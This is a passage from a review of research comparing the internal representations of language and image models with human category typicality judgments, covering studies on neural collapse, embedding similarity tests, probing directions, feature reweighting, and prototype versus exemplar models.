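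$$v_i = \frac{1}{Ps}\sum_m u_m o_{im}, \qquad u_m = \frac{1}{Ps}\sum_i v_i o_{im},$$

where $o_{im}$ is the value of feature $m$ for item $i$ and $P$ is the number of items. An item's typicality is a sum of its features weighted by the prototype, and the prototype is a sum over all the items weighted by their typicality.

Here is a small invented example. Its strongest pattern has prototype weights of 0.85 and 0.53, and $Ps$ is 2.29.

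| Animal | Feathers (1) or gills (−1) | Flies (1), has a swim bladder (−1) or neither (0) | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Penguin | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Shark | −1 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Trout | −1 | −1 | −0.60 |

The robin's typicality is (0.85 + 0.53)/2.29, and the penguin's is 0.85/2.29. The network received no labels saying which animals were birds, whereas Rosch and Mervis needed a list of members before they could count shared attributes. But this prototype describes how birds differ from fish rather than what an average bird is like, and the most typical animals lie at the two ends of the axis, as they would for a linear classifier. An imaginary animal with twice the robin's value on both features would score 1.20 against the same prototype.

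The theory also predicts that networks learn strong, broad distinctions before weaker, finer ones, because the time a pattern takes to learn is roughly proportional to $1/s$. In the example, the other pattern is 2.6 times weaker and takes about 2.6 times as long. When the network has learned only the difference between birds and fish, it gives the penguin a score of 0.45 for flying, which later falls to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare these temporary errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

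This is a good explanation of how a gradient can arise without anyone training for it. It also offers a reason why people verify typical members faster, since the network responds more strongly along the axis to typical items. But the resemblance to people is only qualitative. Murphy and Medin's objection also still applies, because a person chose the features, and different features might have made the penguin more typical than the robin.

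### What learning labels can erase

Networks trained on category names can lose differences in typicality that they represented earlier in training. For *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers, using three types of network and seven standard image datasets. They kept training after the networks could label almost every training image correctly, and measured the last list of numbers each network computed before its category scores.

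Within each category, these lists moved closer to their average. The averages moved towards equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another. For $C$ categories, the cosine similarity between any two averages, measured from that centre, approached $-1/(C-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten categories. Papyan and colleagues called this process neural collapse.

If the process ran to completion, every training photograph labeled "bird", whether of a robin or a penguin, would end up at the same point. All categories would also be equally far apart, so "cat" would be as far from "dog" as from "truck". The network would then assign each image to the category with the nearest average. That would make it a strict prototype model, but one without a typicality gradient, because every training example would sit exactly on its category's prototype.

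In practice, some differences remain. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged ten categories of photographs into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five labels until it showed the usual signs of collapse. A clustering program could still use the small remaining differences to separate the airplanes from the dogs, and a simple classifier trained on the recovered groups identified the original ten categories in new photographs with 93% accuracy.

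The separation of airplanes from dogs shows that information within a category can survive, but not that a network would rank robins above penguins. A network could even reach a perfect Spearman correlation with human ratings of birds through differences so small that they barely affected its answers.

Collapse also depends on the data and on how long training lasts. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a standard classifier did not collapse on new images the way it did on its training images, so it could still represent a new image of a penguin at some distance from the average bird. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), in Papyan and colleagues' own results, variation within categories was about a ten-thousandth of the variation between them for handwritten digits, but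 exceeded it for the hardest collection of photographs. Engineers also usually stop training well before collapse could be complete. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse during training of normal length on two image and two text collections.

Language models also need to keep differences within categories, because they have to use the context to choose between words of the same kind, such as "robin" and "penguin", and couldn't do this if their internal states were identical for both. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped the internal states of 14 models by the word piece that came next, and then grouped similar word pieces into broader categories. In all but one unusual model, differences between contexts with the same next piece made up 79–91% of the total variation, and differences between categories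 only 4–12%. Abrahao also proved, for categories of two word pieces, that the variation within a category must be at least proportional to the information the context gives about which one comes next. Most of the categories in the experiment came from a clustering program, so the result doesn't show whether this variation is related to human typicality.

### Whether the match is worth having

One argument for matching human categories is that people's choices depend on how they understand their situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked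 will wrongly conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

A test of this idea used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their behaviour. The program was given the routes of simulated travellers in three mazes with shortcuts that some travellers didn't understand. One of these travellers could reach the preferred goal in only one of the mazes. A program that modelled only goals inferred the wrong one with high confidence, while a program that also modelled how the traveller understood the maze inferred the right one. 100 people judged the same routes, and their inferences were closer to those of the second program.

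The later paper *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can try to align values. The maze experiment supports a weaker claim. The successful program modelled the traveller's misunderstanding while correctly representing the shortcuts as open. So a system may need an accurate model of human concepts, but it doesn't follow that its own categories have to match them. The experiment also involved an all-or-nothing misunderstanding rather than a graded category, but the reasoning extends naturally to typicality. For example, someone who asks for fruit to put in a child's lunch probably doesn't want olives, even though olives are botanically fruits.

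Ying and colleagues make a different argument, about how researchers test AI systems. They had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and social support. Each benchmark allowed one correct answer per question, but on average people agreed with that answer only 69.7% of the time. On whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Many people also confidently chose intermediate ratings, so these ratings weren't just a sign of uncertainty. A system that matched the official answers perfectly would often answer differently from people. Where a question has no correct answer beyond what people think, the full range of their judgments is a better standard than a single answer.

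The argument doesn't apply to questions with correct answers. Ying and colleagues themselves exclude tasks such as proving theorems and predicting protein structures, where copying human errors could do harm. Some everyday categories also need sharp boundaries. A program that checks food for peanuts has to treat an unusual peanut product exactly as it treats peanut butter.

Human gradients also include much that a designer might not want to copy. They partly reflect which things people have heard of, and they differ between cultures. A network with a single gradient can't match both the Menominee and the European American fishermen, and averaging everyone's ratings would favour the larger group. If people consider men more typical engineers than women, a hiring program that matched their gradient would reproduce that prejudice.

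These objections are strong against using typicality to decide what belongs in a category, but much weaker against representing typicality. People can rate some odd numbers as better examples than others and still judge the category to be well defined. A network could likewise use a sharp rule to find peanuts and human typicality judgments to guess what someone means by "fruit".

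## Comparing language models' internal representations with typicality norms

To find out whether a language model represents robins as more typical birds than penguins, researchers usually rank bird names by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the embedding of "bird". They correlate this ranking with typicality norms, then average the correlations over many categories.

Some researchers replace the embedding of "bird" with the average of the embeddings of all the birds on the list, which can change the order in which the birds rank by similarity. Suppose embeddings contained only two numbers, and a model represented "bird" as (1, 0), "penguin" as (4, 3), "robin" as (3, 4) and "sparrow" as (5, 12). "Penguin" would be closest to "bird", but "robin" would be closest to the average of the three birds, which is about (4, 6.3).

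| Bird | Similarity to "bird" | Similarity to the average of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Robin | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Sparrow | 0.38 | 0.99 |

The penguin is the most typical bird by one measure and the least typical by the other. The average of the individual birds' embeddings is a prototype in the psychologists' sense. The embedding of the word "bird" depends on how writers use the word, and it may be far from that average.

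### Early results

Word2vec, a program released in 2013, learns one fixed embedding per word by predicting which words occur near each other. In 2019 Tom Heyman and Geert Heyman used it to predict human typicality ratings. The average correlation over 16 categories was only 0.29, according to *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024), and an older model built by counting words did better.

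In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) used probabilities instead of cosine similarity. They gave each model the words "A robin is a" and measured the log probability of "bird". Since the predicted word is the same for every bird, robins can't score higher merely because "robin" is a common word. For the 565 items in Rosch's 1975 norms, the correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41, and larger models mostly did better. But a simple program that only stored sequences of up to five words from Wikipedia did nearly as well as several of the smaller networks, so some of the correlation may come from stock phrases.

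In another experiment, Misra and colleagues tested a subtler effect of typicality. People who learn that robins have some unfamiliar property are fairly willing to conclude that all birds have it, and less willing if they learn it about penguins. The researchers measured the probability a model assigned to "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax", where "dax" is a made-up verb. A model might repeat "can dax" after any category name, so they also measured the probability of the same claim about an unrelated category, and of the original claim after a scrambled premise. These two controls accounted for 43% of the variation in the scores. After removing their influence, the researchers still found a modest relationship between the scores and typicality.

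Vemuri and colleagues extended the embedding test to 27 categories and to image models. Their human data came from 250 people who named as many members of each category as they could in 30 seconds, and they treated a member as typical if many people named it. This measure, production frequency, correlates only moderately with typicality ratings, so a model could do well on the test partly by representing how readily a word comes to mind.

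For each image model, they collected photographs of every item, replaced most of the backgrounds with plain white, and averaged the embeddings. Averaging turned out to be important. With one randomly chosen photograph per bird, the correlation for one network varied from −0.25 to 0.47 over 100 attempts. These are some of the average correlations across categories:

| Model | Trained on | Mean correlation |
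|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Text | 0.43 |
| GloVe | Text | 0.42 |
| word2vec | Text | 0.22 |
| XLNet | Text | 0.09 |
| ViT-Huge | Images | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | Images | 0.14 |
| Inception-v3 | Images | 0.01 |
| CLIP, embeddings of words | Images with captions | 0.41 |
| CLIP, embeddings of photographs | Images with captions | 0.26 |
| MiniLM and AlexNet combined | Text and images | 0.50 |

The 11 text models averaged 0.33 and the 14 image models averaged 0.07. Newer models had no clear advantage, since GloVe and AlexNet were among the oldest in their groups. The image models were at a disadvantage because the people in the study named words and never saw the photographs, and the networks had not been trained on images of objects cut out and placed on a white background.

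The rise from 0.43 to the combined score of 0.50 doesn't establish that photographs add much to what text contains. Vemuri and colleagues chose the weights for the two models separately in each category, using the same items on which they then scored the result. Adding a predictor can't make such a fit worse. Even if AlexNet ranks the members of a category backwards, it can raise the score, because a negative weight reverses the order.

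### One model, several scores

All of these results depend on how researchers extract a typicality score from the model. In *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023) tried different extraction methods on a single model, BERT, a 2018 network trained to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. They compared the scores with Rosch's ratings and with British ratings published in 2005.

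| Method of scoring a member | British younger adults | Rosch's students |
|---|---|---|
| How common the word is (no network) | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the member's name in place of the category's name in Wikipedia sentences | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Probability of "bird" in "A robin is a bird" | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Cosine similarity of averaged embeddings | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Cosine similarity of the closest senses | 0.47 | 0.39 |

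The last method deals with words that have several meanings. "Orange" can be a fruit, a colour or a company, and averaging the word's embeddings over many sentences mixes these meanings. Renner and colleagues clustered BERT's embeddings of each word, so that different uses could fall into different clusters, and compared only the most similar pair of clusters for the member and the category. The gain was largest for tools, where the correlation rose by 0.2. That category's name has eight senses in WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings.

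Even the best of these figures is far from 1, but so is the agreement between the two sets of people. On the items they shared, Rosch's ratings correlated at 0.66 with those of the younger British adults and at 0.57 with those of older ones. A model can't be expected to match both countries' norms much better than they match each other. The two British age groups correlated at 0.86, however, so a model of British typicality in particular still had a lot of room to improve. (BERT's scores also benefit slightly from selection, because for the embedding methods Renner and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best.)

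A similarity measure based on WordNet's hierarchy and word frequency did about as well as BERT, correlating at 0.47 with the younger British adults' ratings and 0.45 with those of Rosch's students. Adding the measure's standardized scores to BERT's standardized closest-sense scores raised the correlations to 0.55 and 0.53. This sum used no weights fitted to the ratings, so the gain is more convincing than the one from adding AlexNet. It means that BERT's embeddings, read in this way, lacked some of the information that predicts typicality.

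### Good groups and poor gradients

Shani and colleagues ran the largest embedding test so far, on models with up to 72 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic studies: 48 from Rosch's 1973 ratings, 552 from her 1975 ratings and 449 from McCloskey and Glucksberg.

They grouped the items using k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps. As mentioned earlier, the resulting groups matched human categories fairly well, with an adjusted mutual information of about 0.55 at the models' best layers. BERT-large reached 0.60 with only 340 million parameters. In copies of OLMo-7B saved during training, the score rose early, from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

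The same models did much worse on typicality. These are the correlations for some of them, using the embeddings at the input layer:

| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text network (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
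| Mistral 7B | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Shani and colleagues highlight BERT's 0.38, but that figure comes from the set with only 48 items, and word2vec did better than BERT on all three sets. They attribute the pattern to training. BERT, an encoder, learns to fill a gap using the words on both sides, whereas Llama and Mistral, which are decoders, learn to predict the next word from only the preceding ones. Encoders also grouped items better than decoders in a smaller comparison of model families with similar training data, so differences in data probably don't explain the whole pattern.

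Shani and colleagues also report a trade-off in which the layers that separate categories best are poor at tracking typicality, but their tables support this only weakly. Such a trade-off would make sense if separating categories meant squeezing the members of each one together, as in neural collapse. Of the 30 networks listed, the typicality correlation was lower at the layer that grouped best than at the input layer for 21 on the smallest set, 18 on McCloskey and Glucksberg's items, and only 15 on the largest set. The drop was large for CLIP's text network (from 0.53 to 0.13 on the smallest set), but the correlation rose for several other models.

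### What the cosine leaves out

The input layer contains only a fixed embedding for each word piece, so it is a poor place to look for knowledge about birds. Misra and colleagues note that one of their models split "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", and the average of those two embeddings may have little to do with ostriches. The decoders also group items very badly at this layer. The text of the study gives an average grouping score of about 0.45 at the input layer, but its table lists scores below 0.04 for Llama 3 8B on all three sets. A model's success at grouping and its failure at typicality can therefore come from different layers.

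That can't be the whole explanation, since typicality correlations mostly stayed below 0.2 at the layers that grouped best. There the comparison with a category's name causes trouble of its own. Shani and colleagues put each word into the sentence "This is a ___" and compared the resulting embeddings. This works for "robin" and "bird", but "This is a furniture" isn't English. A category name may also differ from its members' names in frequency, grammar and number of meanings, and any of these could affect the cosine similarity. Shani and colleagues consider multiple meanings unlikely to matter, because the median word in their data has only two. Yet Renner and colleagues counted an average of 4.9 senses for Rosch's category names, and separating senses improved BERT's scores. (It is also unclear which comparison produced the published numbers, because the captions of the tables describe similarity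 to a category's average instead of its name.)

*Approximating Cognitive Representations Using Space* describes a method in which people arrange words in space, which puts the human data in a form closer to the model's. The arrangements reproduce familiar typicality effects. Researchers can compare distances between words in the arrangements with distances in the model, without assuming that a rating from 1 to 7 corresponds to a cosine.

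Pooling categories can lower the scores further. Suppose people rate three birds 1, 3 and 5 and three pieces of furniture 2, 4 and 6, where 1 is most typical. A model gives the birds similarities of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 to "bird", and the furniture 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 to "furniture". The model orders each category perfectly, but the rank correlation over all six items is only 0.71 because every bird has a higher similarity than any piece of furniture. Shani and colleagues seem to have pooled items in this way, since they mark correlations as small as 0.084 as statistically significant on the largest set. That fits a sample of 552 items, whereas a single category of 55 items would need a correlation of about 0.27 to be significant. The within-category averages that Renner and colleagues and Vemuri and colleagues report are therefore not directly comparable with these lower figures.

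### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues draw a more ambitious conclusion from a measure of how well a grouping compresses information. They score a grouping $C$ of a set of items $X$ as

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c\rVert^2,$$

where $e_i$ is an item's embedding, $\bar{e}_c$ is the average embedding of its group, and $\beta$ is a weight that they set to 1. Lower scores are better. The sum measures distortion, the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The term $I(X;C)$ measures complexity, the number of bits of information that an item's group provides about which item it is:

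$$I(X;C) = \log_2|X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of items in group $c$. For eight items, a single group has a complexity of 0 bits and usually a lot of distortion. Two groups of four have a complexity of 1 bit. Eight groups of one have a complexity of 3 bits and no distortion at all.

The models' k-means clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep less compact categories that are more useful for flexible reasoning.

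The design of the comparison makes this result almost inevitable. For example, if a model places a robin at 1, a bat at 2, a penguin at 5 and a seal at 6 along a line, k-means groups the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal, whereas people group the robin with the penguin and the bat with the seal.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: birds, mammals | 1 | 4 | 5 |
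| K-means: robin and bat, penguin and seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

K-means scores better because it reduces distortion in the same embeddings that determine the score. Any grouping made on other grounds would probably score worse, including one taken from a different model. In a space built from human similarity judgments, the robin and the penguin might be neighbours, and the model's clusters might then be the inefficient ones.

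The complexity term is also a problem because it depends on category sizes, which Rosch chose herself. For a given number of groups, complexity is highest when all the groups are the same size. Rosch's ten categories had 50 to 60 members each, so their complexity is about 3.3 bits, almost the maximum for ten groups. K-means can produce uneven clusters, which have lower complexity, but the similar sizes of Rosch's categories are not evidence of how people organize what they know.

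Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between 13 models' compression scores and their results on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. They take this as support for the idea that the apparent inefficiency of human categories serves flexibility. It is hard to see how, since the comparison involved no people. The compression results do show that human categories are not the tightest groups available in these models' embeddings, but the imperfect overlap between clusters and categories had already shown that the two differ.

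### Searching for the right direction

Cosine similarity does not give more weight to the parts of an embedding that are relevant to typicality. If a model represents typicality along a few directions among thousands, differences in topic or grammar could easily hide it. Work on event plausibility, a related graded judgment, suggests that this can happen.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that the probabilities 35 language models assigned to sentences did not reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction inside models instead. They used pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer, which is impossible, and one about baking a cake inside a sigh, which makes no sense. For each pair, they subtracted one internal state from the other at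 the final full stop, then averaged the differences:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k^{+} - r_k^{-}\right).$$

Here $r_k^{+}$ and $r_k^{-}$ are the internal states for the two sentences in pair $k$. The result, $\bar{v}$, is a direction from one kind of sentence to the other. Multiplying a new sentence's internal state by $\bar{v}$, entry by entry, and adding up the products shows how far along that direction the state lies.

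In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted new pairs of sentences at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. They also worked on pairs designed to mislead, where probabilities systematically favoured the wrong sentence. For example, a traveller can fund scientific research and a microscope can't, but "microscope" is more closely associated with "research".

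Lepori and colleagues then tried to predict how people's answers to each sentence would be split. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the proportion of people choosing each answer from the sentence's position along three directions, and always tested it on a sentence left out of the fitting. The table gives some results for Gemma 2 9B. Each prediction is the percentage of people expected to judge the event possible.

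| Event | People who said "possible" | Prediction from internal directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

People disagree about how to classify staying awake for five days, much as they do about bookends, and the prediction from the model's internal directions also falls in the middle. Across the datasets, these directions predicted both the proportions of people's responses and the amount of disagreement better than sentence probability did.

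The contrast with the typicality results is striking, but the two tests differ in almost everything. Lepori and colleagues used labelled sentences to find the directions, chose the best layer for each one, and fitted the final predictions to human answers. The cosine test involves no fitting. Flexible fitting alone doesn't explain their success, because the same procedure did worse with random directions and with the directions along which the models' states vary most. Still, a trained readout can pick up information that a model contains but never uses. (Lepori and colleagues offer preliminary evidence against this: adding the directions to the internal states of two models made their sentences less plausible.)

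A low correlation between cosine similarity and human typicality ratings is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a typicality gradient. It is stronger evidence that the gradient isn't a dominant feature of the model's representation space, which matters when people use plain cosine similarity to search documents or recommend products.

More recently, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for category membership. It compared two ways of finding an item's category in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. One represented each category by the average of its members, much as the embedding test can, and the other used directions derived from how the model gets from an item to its category when completing a sentence. Averages identified the right category for 44% of organisms and 47% of people,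 while the derived directions did so for 72% and 89%. Adding and subtracting these directions also changed the model's answers more often than doing the same with averages. The derived directions still made some mistakes that resemble human ones, such as placing the dolphin correctly among the cetaceans but then under fish.

Sakata and colleagues tested only whether an item belongs to a category, not how typical it is. A similar test of typicality could find the direction that runs from atypical to typical members of some categories, such as birds and fruit, and then rank vehicles along it without using any ratings of vehicles. If the ranking matched people's, the model would have a general representation of typicality that cosine similarity had missed. The choice of sentence might also matter. A model has little need to represent how typical a bird a robin is when it processes "This is a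 robin", but including examples in the prompt might cause it to do so.

Outsiders can't run these tests of internal states on closed models, including the strongest commercial ones, because their owners don't release the weights. Vemuri and colleagues included an OpenAI product, which scored 0.30, but it was a separate embedding service, not a chat model. The models in Shani and colleagues' typicality tables all have downloadable weights and date from 2024 or earlier. Anyone can ask a closed model to rate how typical robins and penguins are of birds, but its ratings would not reveal how it represents them internally.

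## Comparing image models with human typicality and classification judgments

Vemuri and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between image networks and human typicality, but the people in their study had named words and never saw the photographs. When people and networks respond to the same pictures, their responses can match much more closely.

### A classifier's confidence

In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) tested whether image classifiers give higher scores to pictures that people find more typical. For each of eight everyday categories, they chose 16 new photographs that varied as much as possible. Thirty people rated how typical each photograph was from 1 to 7, following Rosch and Mervis's instructions. The networks, AlexNet, OverFeat and GoogLeNet, had learned to sort 1.2 million photographs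 into 1,000 categories without typicality ratings.

The table gives some of the Spearman correlations between people's average ratings and the probability each network assigned to the correct category. The last column is for a classifier based on SIFT, an older method that describes an image with hand-designed features.

| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
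| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Typicality ratings from two halves of the raters correlated at 0.92, so the networks fell well short of the agreement between people, but a correlation of 0.67 is high for systems trained only on labels. The SIFT classifier learned from the same collection and did much worse, so not every classifier produces such a typicality gradient. GoogLeNet was the best of the three networks at recognising objects but had no advantage in predicting typicality. With 16 pictures per category, the figures for single categories are imprecise.

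Unlike a logit, a softmax probability depends directly on the scores of rival categories. Lake and colleagues tried both as measures of typicality and found little difference, with average correlations with human ratings of 0.65 to 0.69 for the logits. Rival categories may still affect the logits, because training a network to tell categories apart can lower its "mug" logit for a mug that looks like a bucket.

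They also tested a simple prototype model. For each category, they averaged a network's internal representations of 1,300 training photographs, then compared each new photograph with that average. At the top layer, this comparison predicted typicality as well as the classifier's own output did. Its predictions got steadily worse at lower layers, so the typicality gradient seems to depend on features learned in the network's later layers.

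People ranked spotless yellow bananas highest, while the OverFeat network scored a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly. Since most real bananas have blemishes, people may have been comparing the pictures with an ideal, as they do when judging examples of the category "things to eat on a diet". OverFeat also scored decorative couch pillows higher than bed pillows, perhaps because its training photographs included few bed pillows, in which case the scores reflected the selection of photographs more than anything about pillows.

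### Reweighting the features

A network might have the features people use but weight them incorrectly. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, tested this with similarity judgments. They collected 120 photographs for each of six categories, including animals, fruits and furniture, and obtained ten ratings of every pair within a category, on a scale from 0 (not similar at all) to 10.

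They measured a network's similarity between two images by multiplying their lists of features entry by entry and adding up the products. To reweight the features, they multiplied each product by an adjustable weight:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk},$$

where $f_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ for image $i$. If every weight is 1, this is the network's original similarity. An algorithm chose the weights that brought the similarities closest to people's ratings, with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the thousands of weights could have fitted accidental patterns in the ratings.

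Suppose a network has only two features, stripes and hooves, and represents a zebra as (2, 1), a tiger as (2, 0) and a horse as (0, 1). The zebra's similarity is 4 to the tiger and 1 to the horse. With a weight of 0.25 for stripes and 3 for hooves, the similarities become 1 and 3, so the zebra is now more similar to the horse. Reweighting doesn't change the network's features, and it couldn't have helped if the network had no feature for hooves.

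The table shows the results for VGG, the network that matched people best. The first column of figures gives the reliability of the human ratings, and the others give the proportion of variation in those ratings that the model explains.

| Set | Human reliability | Original | Reweighted, new photographs | Reweighted, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
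| Mixed objects | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Peterson and colleagues emphasise the scores for new pairs, but the photographs in those pairs had each appeared in other pairs during fitting. The scores for entirely new photographs are a better test of how well the weights generalise. Reweighting still helped in every set with these photographs, but much less for automobiles and furniture. Furniture also had the lowest score before reweighting, as one might expect of a category whose members look so different from one another.

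Human ratings of the animals formed distinct clusters and a sensible family tree, but similarities based on the network's original features formed neither. Reweighting the features restored most of this structure. For example, in a test with new animal photographs, the original features grouped primates with four-legged animals, while the reweighted features separated them.

Weights that worked for one set mostly failed on others. Weights fitted to animals explained only 2% of the variation for furniture, compared with 19% for the original features. Peterson and colleagues liken the weights to attention in exemplar models, and people may well attend to different features when comparing chairs than when comparing monkeys. A simpler reason is that 120 photographs of animals provide little information about most of the network's features.

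Fitting one set of weights to all six sets raised the explained variation from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues report similar success at predicting each set from weights fitted to the other five, but those figures are puzzling. The score for fruits is 0.63, higher than the 0.53 from weights fitted to fruits. The lowest score, 0.53, is for leaving out animals, which were otherwise the easiest set to predict. The scores would make more sense if they described the five sets used for fitting.

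A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the weights capture more than the ratings used to fit them. A clustering program divided new photographs into categories using either the original or the reweighted similarities. People then learned the categories by trial and error, and were more accurate on those based on the reweighted similarities. But the weights that match human similarity judgments aren't the best ones for naming objects. In *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016) found that reweighting VGG's features lowered their score for telling 19 kinds of animal apart from 0.94 to 0.89.

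### Half a million classifications

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, used network features to compare prototype and exemplar models on photographs. They first collected the CIFAR-10H dataset, in which 2,570 people classified 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, including birds, cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph received about 50 classifications, for a total of 511,400. People agreed on most of the pictures. Where they disagreed, they most often confused cats with dogs, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks.

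People's split answers for a picture are graded judgments, but they may not reflect graded membership. The original photographs are only 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged. If 60% of people call a blurred animal a cat and 40% call it a dog, they disagree about what the picture shows, and none of them need think the animal is partly a cat. People who disagree about how to classify bookends, by contrast, know what bookends are.

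A prototype model compares each image with one average per category, while the exemplar model compares it with 1,000 stored images per category. Both kinds of model calculate distance as a weighted sum of squared feature differences. They then turn distances into similarities, and similarities into probabilities, much as Nosofsky's generalized context model does.

Battleday and colleagues tested three prototype models. The first gave every feature the same weight, the second fitted one set of weights to people's choices, and the third fitted a separate set for each category. The third can therefore represent some categories as more varied than others, which an average alone can't do.

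The choice of features made far more difference than the choice of model. Features from AlexNet and DenseNet, both trained to classify such photographs, predicted people's choices well. Raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, and a network trained without labels all did poorly. With AlexNet or DenseNet features, the fitted prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model. The best prototype and exemplar models also predicted people's choices better than DenseNet's probabilities did, especially for ambiguous pictures. The best prototype model predicted people's second most common answer 3% better than DenseNet's probabilities did and 2% better than the exemplar model did.

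These prototype models represent each category by a single average, but the successful ones also had hundreds or thousands of weights fitted to human choices. The version with equal weights did less well, so the results don't show that people's choices simply follow the distance to an average in a network's original space.

### What this does to the laboratory debate

Exemplar models had usually outperformed prototype models in laboratory studies, where items have only a few features. Battleday and colleagues used simulations to show that this advantage depends on the number of features. When categories had complicated shapes and few features, exemplar models began to outperform prototype models as the number of training items grew. With many features and many training items, the two did equally well.

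Extra features can help a prototype model tell categories apart. Suppose the members of category A lie at −1 and 1 on a line, and the only member of B lies at 0. A's average is also 0, so a prototype model can't separate the categories, although an exemplar model can. If both members of A score 1 on a second feature and the member of B scores 0, the prototypes become (0, 1) and (0, 0), and every item is closest to its own category's prototype.

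Classifiers such as DenseNet learn features that let flat boundaries separate the categories, which favours prototype models. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this but note that prototype and exemplar models also did about equally well on pixel and edge features, which were not trained to separate the categories. That reply is only partly convincing, because neither kind of model predicted people's judgments well from those features. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, since only the prototype model had a version with separate weights for each category. An equivalent exemplar model would have needed too much computation.

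*Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a preprint of the same work, claimed that prototype models outperform exemplar models. The published version says only that the two kinds of model perform comparably, which the evidence supports better.

CIFAR-10H can't show what people remember, because nobody knows which birds and trucks the participants had seen before. The model's 1,000 stored pictures per category only stood in for those memories. To control what people had seen, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, taught novices to sort photographs of rocks into ten geological types. Training used nine pictures per type, and tests took place immediately and about a week later. The researchers expected these conditions to favour prototypes, because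 the categories were natural and fairly large and memories of single items should fade.

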